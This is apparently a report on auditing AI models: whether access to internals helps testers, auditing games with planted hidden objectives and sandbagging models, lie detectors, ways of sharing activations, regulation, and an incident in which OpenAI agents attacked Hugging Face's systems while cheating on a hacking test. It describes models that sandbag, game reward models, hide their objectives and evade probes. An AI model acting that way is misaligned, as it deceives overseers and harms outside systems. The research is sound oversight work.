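The method depends on log-probabilities because a model may be slightly more likely to admit to having been untruthful after a lie than after an honest answer, but still deny it nearly every time. Suppose the chance of an admission is 2% after a lie and 0.1% after an honest answer. A single reply would almost certainly be a denial in both cases. If the tester asked the question 500 times, they would expect 10 admissions after a lie and 0.5 after an honest answer. That difference is clear, but measuring it takes hundreds of queries. A model that always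 reasons first, such as GPT-6 Astra, would also produce new reasoning each time, so the count might not measure the same thing as the original log-probabilities.

A provider's rules may not allow more detailed questions. Anthropic warns that several Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. The API labels such refusals "reasoning_extraction". Anthropic directs developers to the thinking blocks instead, but these contain a summary that may leave out part of the reasoning.

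A developer or attacker who expected the question about truthfulness could also train the model to answer it more convincingly. To detect this, a tester would need evidence other than the model's answers, such as its activations or a record of its training.

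## Do testers with internal access find more?

Access to a model's internal states helps a tester only if it reveals faults that prompts would miss, or reveals them sooner. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits require this access. Researchers have since hidden known faults in models and given testers different tools to find them, which provides evidence for evaluating that argument.

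### The case against black-box audits

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so a black-box tester has to guess which ones matter.
2. Such guesses tend to miss faults that appear only on unusual inputs, such as backdoors and jailbreaks.
3. A black-box tester cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the tester cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked its answer.
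4. The results depend on how the tester designs the inputs, and a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the flaw.
5. Explanations of a model's decisions that rest only on inputs and outputs are often unreliable.
6. White-box access allows stronger attacks, the study of internal mechanisms, and fine-tuning, which can bring out dormant abilities.
7. So white-box access, together with "outside-the-box" information such as training data and documentation, allows substantially more scrutiny than black-box access.

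The number of possible inputs is certainly too large to test them all, as the arithmetic for three-token triggers showed. Some of the other limits also apply to testers with internal access. Someone who can read a network's activations still can't examine a filter that runs outside the network. A developer who knows an activation detector can train a model to evade it, just as a developer who knows a set of test prompts can train a model to pass them. Explanations based on internal states are often unreliable too, since activation oracles and natural language autoencoders invent details.

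White-box testers can do everything black-box testers can, so their access allows more scrutiny almost by definition, if "more scrutiny" means a wider choice of methods. But they won't necessarily find more faults. Audits have deadlines, and a tester who spends a day on a misleading internal signal has a day less to test prompts. Experiments are needed to show whether the extra access helps in practice.

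### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They trained Claude on artificial documents describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

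The model also began to exploit the other five, although no training example had rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever it had learned that reward models score highly. The researchers also trained it to hide this objective when questioned. The teams knew none of this and had about three days.

| Team | Access | How it found the answer | Researcher-hours |
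|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder features and prefilling | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefilling, then keyword searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Interface only | Did not find it | Over 70 |

Team 4, which had no white-box access, identified fewer than 15% of the model's odd behaviours and never found their cause. This doesn't clearly show an advantage for white-box access, because the three successful teams also had the training data, and all three succeeded by finding the artificial documents in it. These documents made up about 450 of the 4.5 million sequences (0.01%).

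Team 3 had permission to use the weights but only sent prompts to the model. The team used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. It started replies with what looked like private notes, ending in "I should remember not to mention". Some continuations mentioned reward models and an invented Oxford study of their errors, which gave the team keywords to search for. The team had just found the documents another way, by searching for a fictional name that the document-writing model overused. Black-box access and the training data were therefore enough to find the documents.

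No team had the weights without the data, so the game can't show how much internal access helps on its own. Even the sparse autoencoders depended on the data, because Teams 1 and 2 trained them on it and interpreted features by reading the training passages that activated them most.

A later check further weakens the case for the sparse autoencoders. Team 1 had found its feature by running the model on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." Marks and colleagues entered the same sentence into a semantic search, which uses a small, separate model to find documents with a similar meaning. One of the artificial documents ranked 20th in the results, so a tester could have found the answer without access to the audited model.

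The search usually failed when the query was an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with needless chocolate. Sparse autoencoder features still worked on some of these examples, which is better evidence that they revealed something the model had learned but did not disclose. Marks and colleagues conclude that such tools can in principle help an audit, but that showing this would take more blind experiments.

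The task may have been possible from outside, even though Team 4 failed. In follow-up tests, the researchers had the model complete unfinished descriptions of an assistant with strange habits, without the usual chat format. Of 500 completions, 11.4% contained crucial information about the reward-model errors. Team 4 had too many possible explanations to choose from. For example, it couldn't rule out that someone had trained each odd behaviour into the model directly, whereas a team with the data could check.

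### Models that underperform on purpose

The three successful teams in Anthropic's game also had an easier task than a real auditor, because every team knew that something was wrong with the model. The UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research organisation, removed this advantage in a game about sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed below their true ability unless the prompt contained a password (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them strange behaviours to make them look suspicious.

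A blue team of three or four people received the weights and test results of all five models. It had 160 person-hours to decide which models were sandbagging, using transcripts, prompts and activation probes. In a second phase, it had 80 more hours and could also fine-tune the models.

| Model | What the red team had built | Verdict without fine-tuning | Verdict with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
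| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks by imitating a weaker model | Missed | Caught |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges | Caught | Missed |
| Baobab | Honest, but overuses double negatives | False alarm | False alarm |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches language | False alarm | Cleared |
| Yew | Honest; a small Llama model padded with layers that do nothing | False alarm | False alarm |

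The blue team was right about one model in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 right answers on average.

Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes were realistic. The red team had trained it to match the output probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, so its wrong answers resembled those of an honest but weaker model. The honest models' strange habits also attracted suspicion. An automated transcript reader treated Baobab's score of 49.9% on hard science questions as a sign that the unremarkable result was deliberate. Yew looked suspicious because it repeated commands that had already failed, as small models do. The blue team had expected it to be more capable because the padding made it look larger.

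Prompting was no more reliable. The team tried a range of system prompts to see whether any brought out hidden ability, but honest models often improved as much as Cedar did, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task, such as Bible verses. The team never found a way to tell a suspicious improvement from an ordinary one.

The probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. Their scores for Cedar were high on many tasks, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. But they also responded to double negatives, which caused false alarms on Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores looked high only because the team had compared them with too few ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared with a larger set. On Oak, the probes did not respond to the real sandbagging. The team had reason to distrust them, and it reported that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

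Fine-tuning worked better. The blue team trained models on a single correct solution to a test question and measured how much their scores on that test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, which exposed it. But Baobab's score on the science questions also rose by 10 percentage points, so it remained under suspicion. The team ran out of time to fine-tune Yew, or to fine-tune Oak on the hacking challenges. When the researchers fine-tuned Oak on these challenges after the game, its score rose by 35 points, which would probably have exposed it. Training Oak on other tasks had no such effect, because it sandbagged only on the hacking challenges.

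A tester who only wants to know how capable a model is may not need to detect sandbagging. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, whether or not the tester had recognised them as sandbaggers. The tester must be able to change the model's weights to do this, but does not need to read its neurons.

The game did not compare testers with and without internal access, because one team used every method. It shows that having the weights is not enough. The rules even favoured internal methods somewhat, since the red team could train its models to evade black-box monitors but not activation detectors.

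### An automated tester with 13 sets of tools

Both games had few models and few testers, so luck and the testers' skill could have decided much of the outcome. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human testers with an AI agent that can repeat the same audit many times. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model flatters every user, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

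Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour. They taught it through either example conversations or documents that describe it, then trained the model not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method shows the model good denials, and the stronger one also penalises confessions. They report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training against confessing, and on about 2% after the stronger version of it.

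The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. At the end of a run, it submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. With plain chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs (about 37% in an earlier version of the results).

Three black-box methods did best overall, ahead of every internal tool, and all three passed 50%. In each, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time and collects the results. "Black-box" here means only that the tool doesn't read activations or weights. Some of these methods still need more control over the input than a chat interface provides.

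| Tool | What the tester must be able to do | Success rate | Possible through an interface that accepts only complete chat messages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat | Send instructions and messages | 35.5% | Yes |
| Reports from Petri, an automated auditor | Send instructions and messages | 30.9% | Yes |
| Prefilling, in batches | Write the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% | No, unless the provider also accepts an unfinished reply |
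| User sampling, in batches | Make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% | No |
| Text completion, in batches | Send raw text without any chat format | 58.0% | No |

User sampling and text completion fail on such an interface because the provider's software adds the markers for the start and end of each message. To make a model continue as the user, the tester has to end the prompt just after the marker that opens the user's turn. A customer can ask a chatbot to predict what the user would say next, but the chatbot then answers as the assistant, the role in which it was trained to keep secrets.

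The best black-box results therefore show that a provider could make outside tests much more effective by allowing raw text input, without revealing any activations, but they don't show how well an ordinary customer would do.

The five internal tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped mainly with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The tools' average success rate on these models was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for plain chat. On models with the stronger training, their average was between three and four percentage points lower than the rate for plain chat.

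Internal tools sometimes made a large difference. One model was sceptical of specific laws that regulate AI. On the easiest version of this model, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The features and descriptions referred to AI governance, so the agent knew what to ask about. However, two of the batch tools did slightly better, with 15 successes each.

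Internal tools did not help the agent find another behaviour, in which the model praised the work of users from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent made the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training conversations had included such users. The agent then tested how the model treated staff of different companies and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the version.

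The comparison is not quite fair to internal tools. The agent could give the batch tools a hint about what to try next, but the sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools always returned the same analysis of 50 fixed prompts, so the agent couldn't use them to follow up a suspicion. Text completion also had an unusual advantage on models trained on documents about their own behaviour. It succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models, probably because they could write more such documents. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

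### From a signal to a correct conclusion

In *AuditBench*, the agent failed to use good evidence that several tools produced. Sheshadri and colleagues found this by giving the tools' outputs to a judge that already knew the hidden behaviour and asking whether the outputs pointed to it. They use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between how well a tool does in such tests and how much it helps an investigator.

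Part of the gap exists because the agent rarely used some of its tools. The agent never tried the simple version of text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The batch version automates most of the work, which helps explain its much better results.

Other tools misled the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often made it report faults it didn't have. The agent investigated these false reports, which left less time for useful questions, so its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with plain chat.

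The agent also had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which is a strong clue in hindsight, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. It could also misread plain text. Given reports that a model grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, it concluded that the model was flattering the user.

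People have similar problems. In the sandbagging game, the probes pointed to Cedar, but the blue team didn't trust them. In Anthropic's game, the researcher who solved the task in 90 minutes looked at the features active on the sentence's final full stop and went through almost 200 before finding the right one. Looking at the features active on "behaviors", the word just before the full stop, would have led to it much sooner. An expert's small choice of where to look can make a tool seem excellent or useless, and an outside tester with a few days of access has little time to learn which choices work.

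### What more data can replace

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) replaced the investigator with a small neural network, the detector, trained separately for each of three audit tasks. They varied the detector's access to the model, the number of queries it could make, and its number of parameters. Internal access helped much more on some tasks than on others.

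The fairness task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups:

gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

Across 1,650 small classifiers trained with gaps of different sizes, access to internal layers reduced the error of the estimate by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the detector was reasonably large.

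This result follows from the definition of the gap, which refers only to outputs. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in the other, so the gap is 0.15. A tester who simply compares samples from both groups would have a standard error of

50 applicants per group: √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 50) ≈ 0.10
5,000 applicants per group: √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5,000 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 5,000) ≈ 0.01

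The first estimate is almost useless and the second is good, and neither tester has looked at a neuron.

Cyberey and colleagues used steering vectors to find a gender bias in credit scoring that the main input test had missed. This is compatible with Goyal and colleagues' result, although the two seem opposed. Goyal and colleagues gave each classifier the applicant's group as an explicit input, so the tester knew what to vary. In the credit-scoring study, inputs revealed the bias clearly only through first names, and steering showed that there was a bias to look for.

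The second task was to catch a developer who falsifies answers. The tester sends an input, and the developer returns the model's response to a different one. A bank might do this to hide that its model rejects certain applicants. The researchers trained 1,500 more small classifiers and chose substitute inputs that were as close as possible to the real ones but produced the opposite decision.

If the tester sees only the decision, the detector's AUROC is 0.50, which is chance, however many queries the tester makes. Any applicant could be approved, so the word "approved" alone doesn't show where it came from. Averaged over data amounts and detector sizes, the score before the final decision (the logit) added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first hidden layer 0.05. These gains bring the AUROC to about 0.69, so the detector needs internal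 access to beat chance here, but on average that access is far from sufficient. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and keeps details of the applicant that later layers discard.

These networks were tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers, so the figures may not carry over to language models. The simulated developer was also careless, because it passed on the real activations for the substitute input. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers convincingly is harder than faking one output. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer would still need a way to check that the activations are genuine.

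The third task was lie detection in four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench. In the training examples, a system prompt had told the model either to deceive or to be truthful. The detector was given the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

| Access | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and log-probabilities | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
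| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Giving the detector one hidden layer thus improved it slightly more than giving it 30 times as many transcripts. Each additional layer raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less on average. Internal access helped most on Mistral's model, where the detector scored 0.78 from the reply text alone, compared with 0.91 on Google's Gemma.

The useful layer was the one nearest the output, 97% of the way through the network. Full logits are about as useful to a probe as the state after the last layer, so a provider might give testers much of this benefit by returning the logits, though Goyal and colleagues did not test this.

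The table probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of access. The detector received the text only as a compressed count of the tokens, without their order, and the log-probabilities as eight summary numbers. A language model that read the whole transcript would be a stronger baseline, and so would the method of Hollinsworth and colleagues, who asked each model whether it had been truthful. The hidden layer may also contain traces of the instruction to lie, in which case the detector was partly recognising that instruction.

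The results on other kinds of lie support that suspicion. With all the layers and all the data, the AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie in the training examples, but averaged 0.67 on kinds the detector had not seen. When Llama and Mistral lied by picking a wrong answer to a hazardous question, the detector did no better than guessing. For this kind of lie, log-probabilities alone worked better than log-probabilities plus hidden layers. More transcripts also made the detectors that read hidden layers slightly worse on unfamiliar lies. A hidden state contains far more detail than a few log-probabilities, so a detector that reads it has more chances to learn patterns that hold only in its training examples.

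Internal access therefore helps an auditor most when the fault is familiar. An auditor who has examples of a particular kind of lie can examine neuron states in one layer instead of reading thousands of transcripts, but without such examples, data from extra layers may add little or even mislead.

### Planted faults and natural ones

Except for the fairness and falsification tasks, these experiments used language models that researchers had trained or instructed to misbehave. Training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small and readable part of its internal states, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that arose gradually from a huge amount of text. Planted behaviours can also be easier for black-box testers to find, as the success of text completion on document-trained models suggests.

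Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had an AI agent look for surprising answers and investigate their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a short program containing the function

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

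where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With the arguments 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma claimed that they run from 2 to 9. It made a mistake of this kind in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had caused most of the errors.

The researchers then turned such findings into a prediction task for other agents. Each agent received the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. Some agents could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, but none of these tools improved the predictions on either Gemma or the smaller Qwen3-8B.

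The gap between tools and their users explains only part of the result. The predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the one in *AuditBench*, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The tools improved some predictions but made about as many worse.

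A bigger problem was that the tools' descriptions usually included both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behaviour had a description stating that the feature caused it. An agent that reads "parameter names" and "range of the function" in a list of active concepts still has to guess whether the names led to the mistake, and it could make the same guess from the conversation alone.

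*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, cites work by Karvonen and colleagues and concludes that activation oracles have not given automated investigators clear gains. It treats finding internal tools that provide such gains as an open problem.

Karvonen and colleagues did not allow steering or other interventions, which are the usual way to find out whether an internal state causes a behaviour. The behaviours were also already visible in the conversations, so the tools could not reveal anything missing from the text. Finding a concealed objective is a different task, and the experiment is weak evidence about whether activations would help an auditor do it.

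Internal states did help explain a natural fault, the Russian answers given by early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. The activations led the researchers to suspect badly translated training examples, but they had to search the training data to confirm this, as the successful teams in Anthropic's game had done. An outside tester with the same activations but no training data could have formed the same suspicion, but could not have looked for the faulty examples.

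## Why companies withhold internal states, and the exceptions

Developers have become more willing to show outside testers unreleased models and raw written reasoning, but they seldom share activations. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers of GPT-5 received early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and, for several organisations, the raw reasoning. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes similar access from several companies. Each company provided METR with its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, plus private information about how it used and monitored AI. Neither list includes activations.

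OpenAI says that confidentiality, intellectual property and security limit what it shares. Developers can also cite their users' privacy and the staff time outside tests take. Some of these are good reasons to withhold the weights but poor reasons to refuse an analysis of the activations.

### Theft and imitation

A developer cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. The thief can run the model for free, train away its safeguards and pass it on. This is a good reason not to send the weights to testing organisations, since each would be another target for hackers.

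Under a "de facto white-box" arrangement, however, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the developer can log every request and limit how much data leaves. Suppose the model takes up 140 gigabytes, like Llama 3.3 70B, and the limit is 10 megabytes a day. A tester who tried to smuggle out the weights would need

140,000 megabytes ÷ 10 megabytes per day = 14,000 days ≈ 38 years

Activations could also help a competitor train an imitation. At one layer of a model this size, the residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token, or about 131,000 bits, while the token carries at most 17 bits. The competitor would have about 7,700 times as much data to learn from. Researchers have recovered the final matrix of commercial models from log-probabilities alone, so companies have some reason to worry that others could reconstruct their models.

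The worry justifies withholding activations from ordinary customers, who might collect them for billions of tokens. It is a much weaker reason to refuse a tester who has signed a contract and needs only a small sample. Goyal and colleagues' lie detector, for instance, needed 100 transcripts to detect a familiar kind of lie.

### Secrets, users and staff time

A limit on outgoing data protects a very large file, but not a design choice that can be stated in one sentence. Anyone with a recorded state can count its entries to find the model's width, which OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Charnock and colleagues list exposed design choices among the drawbacks of deeper access for developers. Apollo Research, which wants to inspect training runs, concedes that this involves "some of the most sensitive IP in the world".

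A developer could disguise some of these details. It could pad each state with small random numbers and then rotate it in a way that it keeps secret. Rotation leaves dot products unchanged, so a linear probe still works. Take a state of (3, 4) and a probe direction of (3, −1), and rotate both by 90 degrees, which turns (x, y) into (−y, x):

Before: (3 × 3) + (−1 × 4) = 5
After: (1 × −4) + (3 × 3) = 5

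The tester would not need to know the rotation, because a probe trained on rotated states learns the rotated direction. But the rotation mixes all the units, so the tester could no longer study individual neurons. The rotation also would not hide a training method, which is often the more valuable secret.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold activations from real conversations. Activation oracles can often reconstruct nearby text from activations, so sharing them may amount to sharing the conversation. This reason doesn't apply to prompts that the tester wrote. It matters mainly when a tester needs real traffic, for example as a baseline of ordinary use, and the developer could then use only conversations from users who have agreed.

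Testers may also need to keep their test questions private from developers, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A developer who stored the questions could train the next model on them, and the test would then measure little. OpenAI offers some testers "zero-data retention", under which it does not keep their prompts.

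Sharing internal states takes staff time, which is the hardest burden to avoid. Software built to serve millions of customers quickly isn't designed to save activations, so someone has to set up a separate system, explain it and answer questions. This is less work for a company whose own researchers already record activations. Anthropic, for instance, has probes, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders for its own models. Letting an outside team run these tools on new prompts would still take work, but much less than building them.

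### Analysis in protected hardware

Researchers have proposed a technical solution that would protect both sides' secrets. It uses a processor that encrypts part of its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot normally read it. An analysis would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program, such as a probe that reads one layer, and on what it may output.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and the tester encrypts the prompts. The hardware gets the keys only if it has loaded exactly the agreed program.
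3. The program runs the model, reads the activations and computes the result.
4. The hardware releases the agreed output and deletes everything else. It also signs a certificate that identifies the program and the weights.

The developer never sees the prompts, and the tester never sees the weights or the raw activations.

The limit on output matters because even a harmless-looking probe can leak part of the model's internal state. If a tester sets the probe's direction to (1, 0, 0, …), the score is the first entry of the state. With 8,192 such probes, the tester could read the entire state of a model as wide as Llama 3.3 70B. A stricter rule might allow only one yes-or-no result per prompt. For 1,000 prompts, 125 bytes would leave the machine, compared with about 16 megabytes for the full states.

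This suits a tester who already has a detector and wants to know what it finds, but it works poorly for exploration. Researchers found the hidden objective in Anthropic's auditing game, and the likely cause of the Russian answers, by browsing features and descriptions without knowing what they would find. A system that approves each analysis in advance would slow or prevent this work. Free-text descriptions are also hard to check for secrets. A 500-token description can carry about 8,500 bits, far fewer than the state it describes but enough to include a sentence about the model's training.

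The hardware isn't completely secure either. Security researchers with physical access to a server have extracted the keys that some of these processors use to sign their certificates. A developer that runs the analysis in its own data centre has the same access, so a tester who distrusts the developer would want the machine somewhere else.

### Checking that the activations are real

Without such a certificate, a tester who receives a file of activations has to trust the developer about where they came from. The developer could have run a different model or, as in the falsified-answer experiment of Goyal and colleagues, a different prompt.

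Some checks for a substituted prompt need no special hardware. Because a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, two prompts that share their first 50 tokens must produce the same states at the 50th, apart from small rounding differences. A developer who had swapped one of the prompts for a harmless one would probably fail this check, but a developer who had replaced the shared opening with the same text in both would pass. The tester could also train a small network to recover the words of the prompt from some of the states, then check whether it recovers the right words from the rest.

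These checks would still pass if the developer ran the prompt through a different model, such as a version without the suspected fault. To prevent this, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the weights before the test, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes. Protected hardware could then certify that the activations came from weights with that hash. The tester would still need evidence that customers get the same model. Comparing the tested model's log-probabilities with those from the public interface could provide it, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not return log-probabilities.

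Another solution is to give the weights to one trusted body, such as a government institute, which recomputes a random sample of the records. If the developer has falsified a fraction f of them and the institute checks n, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Sixty random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified record if the developer falsified 5% of the records, but only a 45% chance if it falsified 1%. A developer might need to falsify very few records to hide a problem, so random checks work best alongside checks of the records that matter most to the conclusion.

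These concerns don't apply to open-weight models, whose activations anyone can recompute. Testers don't need their own hardware to do so. Goodfire, a startup that makes tools for analysing model internals, launched a service called Ember that gave remote users access to the internals of models such as Llama 3.3 70B, already interpreted by sparse autoencoders. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, was set up to let researchers run their own analyses on large open-weight models hosted on its servers. These services show that remote neuron-state analysis is practical. Their operators could offer it freely because the models' weights were already public.

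### What the rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explicitly mentions internal states, but mainly for a company's own staff. Companies sign the Code voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Appendix 3.4 of the Code, under which "adequate access" for in-house evaluators includes the model's written reasoning and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits.

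The position of outside evaluators is less clear. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports the view of AVERI, an auditing institute that Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, launched in January 2026. AVERI notes that the Code already requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. A company could therefore give its own team activations and an outside team only a chat interface, and argue that each had the access it needed. Apollo Research wants the authorities to clarify this in guidelines on Appendix 3.5, which covers outside evaluators.

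The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether a company complies when its documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The wording seems broad enough to cover activations, although it doesn't name them. But only the Commission can use this power, so a testing organisation cannot use it to examine a model on its own initiative.

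In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act focus on published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Neither gives outside testers a right to record activations. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which AVERI endorsed and the governor signed in July 2026. According to MINT Research, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries from January 1, 2028. A compliance audit checks whether a company does what the law and its own framework require, and an auditor might be able to check much of that through documents and interviews. Illinois auditors' access to activations probably depends on what the companies have promised. For example, a company that bases a safety claim on a probe may have to let the auditor examine the probe.

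### Six days at OpenAI

In the best-documented case of outside access in 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its premises to investigate an attack by its own AI agents. In July, about 700 of the agents had attacked Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to cheat on a hacking test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

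The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators pointed out gaps in the data in their early reports, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. The number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300, all with the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI also provided a dump of the message board that the agents had used to coordinate, and nine of its researchers answered questions in some depth. The investigators spent about $400,000 worth of free credits on AI agents that helped them read the material.

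The investigators could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model". OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. If so, OpenAI's researchers had no more access to the model than the investigators did. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset.

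The agreement covered seven questions, including one OpenAI had added, about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. It did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts alone are a poor way to answer these last two questions. An investigator would want to change the situation and run the model again, or compare its internal states with those of earlier versions.

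Someone with the encrypted weights could still recompute the activations later from the transcripts, at least in part, but it would be a large job. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, and even one million tokens would produce about 4.6 terabytes of neuron values in a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B. Most transcripts were also missing small pieces, and a gap in the text changes the activations at every later token.

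OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. To check for missing records, they drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agent action that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The check was sensible, although both sets of records came from OpenAI.

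OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. It allowed only 30 verbatim snippets of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased others. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. It also says the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but this pressure will remain as long as access depends on the company's goodwill.

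In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in *Science*, Holz comments on this incident and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta. Holz credits the companies for reporting them but argues that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. That is slightly too strong for the attack itself, because Hugging Face had its own evidence of the intrusion and published a timeline. But Holz is right about the causes, because the agents' reasoning and the model that produced it were available only from OpenAI.

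### The embedded assessors

After details of the attack emerged, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on September 12, 2026. Soon afterwards, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommended that such programmes continuously assess at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' security controls and permissions, and the alignment of the models. It also recommended that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate problems. The paper argues that working inside the company allows tighter security than sending sensitive material out, which answers one of the main objections to deeper access.

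On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the announcement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, published its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | Training runs, to monitor and debug them and improve alignment | Model internals, analysed with Goodfire's own platform |
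| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, and contact with some researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records |
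| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring) | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |

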